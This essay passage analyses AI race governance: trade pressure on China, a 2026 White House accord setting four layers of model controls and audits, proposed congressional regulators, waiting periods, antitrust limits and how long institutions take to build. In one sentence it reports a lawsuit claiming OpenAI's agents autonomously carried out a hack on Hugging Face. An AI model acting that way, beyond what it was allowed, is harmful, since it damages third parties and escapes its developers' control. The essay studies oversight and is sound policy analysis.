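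Suppose, for example, that a pause is worth 3 to the leader but only 1.5 to the follower, because it keeps the follower behind, and that a race is worth 2 to each. The follower will refuse the pause no matter how well anyone can verify it. But if the leader can restrict trade so that racing is worth only 1 to the follower, the follower does better by accepting the pause.

Trade pressure of this kind is a third way to change the incentives to race, alongside tools and standing institutions. It isn't a tool in the sense used here, because it draws on a government's authority and produces no evidence, and it isn't a standing institution, because a government can apply it or drop it at will. Neither side of the argument about toolkits says much about it.

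The premise about China is plausible. Lim and Kok report that Beijing has objected to measures that could limit its ability to catch up. The remedy is less certain to work, because China can restrict trade too. After American tariffs in 2025, it restricted exports of rare earths, which many industries need, and in September 2026 the White House was still trying to restore normal shipments.

Chips may also give the United States less leverage than they once did. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy with a licence, as China tries to build its own. Threatening to withhold those chips would therefore put little pressure on China. But Bessent also thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, in which case China will need foreign chips for some time if it wants to keep up.

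Pressure works best when the other side believes that complying will end it. Iraq had little reason to believe this in the 1990s, and George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, says China already sees an American "zero sum" mindset as the main problem. In the example above, the leader could get the same result by making the pause worth more than 2 to the follower, perhaps by sharing some of the technology's benefits. An offer would be less likely than a threat to confirm Chinese fears, but harder to defend in Washington. Combining offers with threats, as the 1994 deal with North Korea did, seems more promising than using threats alone.

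### The White House accord

American companies all answer to one government, so domestic institutions should be easier to build. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text, which commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

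1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
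4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts on what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

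An outsider could check parts of the accord fairly easily, such as whether a company has hired an evaluator and set up a board committee. Comparing the results would be harder, because each company chooses its own evaluator and the accord sets no common test. The board committee has authority over its company, but directors answer to shareholders, who may lose money if the company waits and its competitors don't.

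The accord also does almost nothing to reduce race pressure. Its signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which treats a structural risk as a separate problem for each company. None of the four layers limits how fast anyone develops AI or makes one company's caution depend on another's.

The text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks already treated it as a success.

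### What Congress could create

When the companies signed, Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published in Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

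| Proposal | What distinguishes it | What the regulator would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Whether a particular model is dangerous enough to block |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Whether a developer's evidence of safety is good enough |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended harm to others, and a power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow | How fast capabilities are growing, and what is driving them |

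Only one power in the table, limiting the growth of capabilities, directly targets the pace of the race. Requiring approval before release would delay a model's sale, but a company could still build the model and use it for its own research, which is Westover's objection to pacing by safety case. Blocking or approving models could still reduce race pressure indirectly. A company gains less from rushing if an unsafe model won't reach customers, and it need not fear losing customers to a competitor that skipped the checks.

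The bills have better prospects than in September because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. They would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

Courts can act without a new law. According to Duball, the plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack argue that the company is responsible even though its agents acted autonomously. If such claims succeed, carelessness will become more expensive for every developer, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic has already warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". However, courts usually act after the harm, often years later, and damages are little use against a catastrophe that a company could not pay for.

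### Waiting periods

A waiting period is a simpler way to slow AI research than limiting capabilities. After finishing a model, a company must wait a fixed time before using it to develop the next one. In his second pacing essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would try this voluntarily for 14 days with each new frontier model.

Suppose a regulator made every company wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model, and each new model sped up research by 20%. Companies would continue their research with the older model during the wait, so they would lose only the extra 20%. Making up that lost work at the faster pace would take a sixth of the waiting time, or 10 to 15 days. A 14-day wait would delay progress by a little over two days. If a new model doubled the pace of research, the longer wait would delay progress by 30 to 45 days. This is a simple calculation rather than a forecast, but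 it shows why a long wait may delay progress only slightly at first, and would delay it more as AI does more of the research.

Unlike a voluntary wait of the same length, a compulsory one would delay every company by a similar amount, so none would fall far behind the others by obeying. To enforce it, the regulator would have to know what companies do with unreleased models, which customers and satellites cannot see. Evaluators embedded in the companies might be able to tell the regulator.

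### Antitrust limits on agreements between companies

Antitrust law may prevent companies from agreeing to wait. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to hold back better products could look like one.

Good intentions may not protect competitors from antitrust law. An American engineers' society once forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this argument because antitrust law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. The case for a joint AI slowdown depends on a similar claim.

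The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Agreeing on a common safety test is probably much less risky than agreeing on release dates or on how much computing to use for research. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that can fine American brokers and bar them from the business because federal law backs it and a government agency supervises it. A similar body for AI would need the same kind of backing to make an unwilling company stop.

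Antitrust law strengthens the case for public authority. Even if every company wanted to slow down and could verify that the others had done so, a joint promise might be illegal without an exemption from Congress. If a law required all of them to wait, they would not need an agreement. A company can also slow down and let an auditor confirm it, as long as it makes the decision independently. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the proposals companies made in September depended on collaboration and, to some extent, on regulation.

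### How long institutions take to build

Past institutions show a pattern that is discouraging for AI. The quick ones had either a defeated opponent or a willing host.

| Institution | Time before it began work | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | About three and a half years from President Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 | Inspect where states had agreed to it |
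| Chemical weapons inspectorate | Four years from the signing of the treaty in 1993, after more than a decade of talks | Inspect members, including at short notice |
| EU AI Act | More than three years from proposal to entry into force in 2024 | Impose binding rules and fines, in stages |
| Weapons inspections in Iraq | About six weeks from the UN resolution of April 1991 | Search a country that had just lost a war |
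| METR's staff inside Anthropic | About five weeks from Amodei's offer in September 2026 | Examine and publish, but not give orders |

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters all expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If a president proposed an international AI agency at the start of 2027, and it took as long to set up as the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would open in the middle of 2030. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

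The forecasters shortened their estimates sharply in a single update, so they could easily be wrong again, in either direction. If progress takes several years longer than they expect, institutions that start now will be in time. If the forecasters are right, new institutions will mostly arrive after AI research has been automated. They may still be useful then, but they will have much more to control. A government that waits for a crisis before acting would start even later.

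Agencies can move much faster when they already have the power they need. The American restrictions of 2026, for example, relied on existing export controls rather than a new regulator. Tools might also give slower institutions more time. Larsen and Dean estimate that their computing cap would add a year, which is two-thirds of the SAFE AI Act's delay, but somebody would first need the authority to impose the cap.

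An agency can also be too slow after it opens. In Gan's model, slower responses to a finding shorten the possible pause. A body that decides by consensus, or whose members can veto its decisions, could respond too late even with excellent evidence.

### Which institutions could work without the tools

An authority can impose a burden on everyone without knowing much about any of them. For example, a court can award damages for a visible hack, and a government can stop chip exports, without needing a chip log or a safety case. Rewarding restraint takes more information, because the authority has to distinguish a company or country that is holding back from one that only claims to be.

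The alert channel could start with just two offices and an agreed list of incidents, though it would not reveal an incident that one side wanted to hide. There is no known way to verify compliance with the agreement on military AI.

The proposed American regulator would depend heavily on evaluations and safety cases. It could begin with existing tests, but they might not settle the decisions it had to make. METR and Anthropic disagreed about the early warning threshold even though METR had seen much of Anthropic's evidence. A regulator with the power to limit the growth of capabilities would face the same disagreement, and lawyers would argue both sides. Unlike METR, it would have the right to decide anyway. This is the clearest advantage of an institution over a tool, though its decision could still be wrong.

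A trade bargain with China would require the most from the tools. The United States could impose restrictions alone, but to lift them in return for restraint, it would have to know what was happening in Chinese data centres, and China would want to know the same about American ones. The methods for checking this are still at the stage of Lucid's 16-chip pilot.
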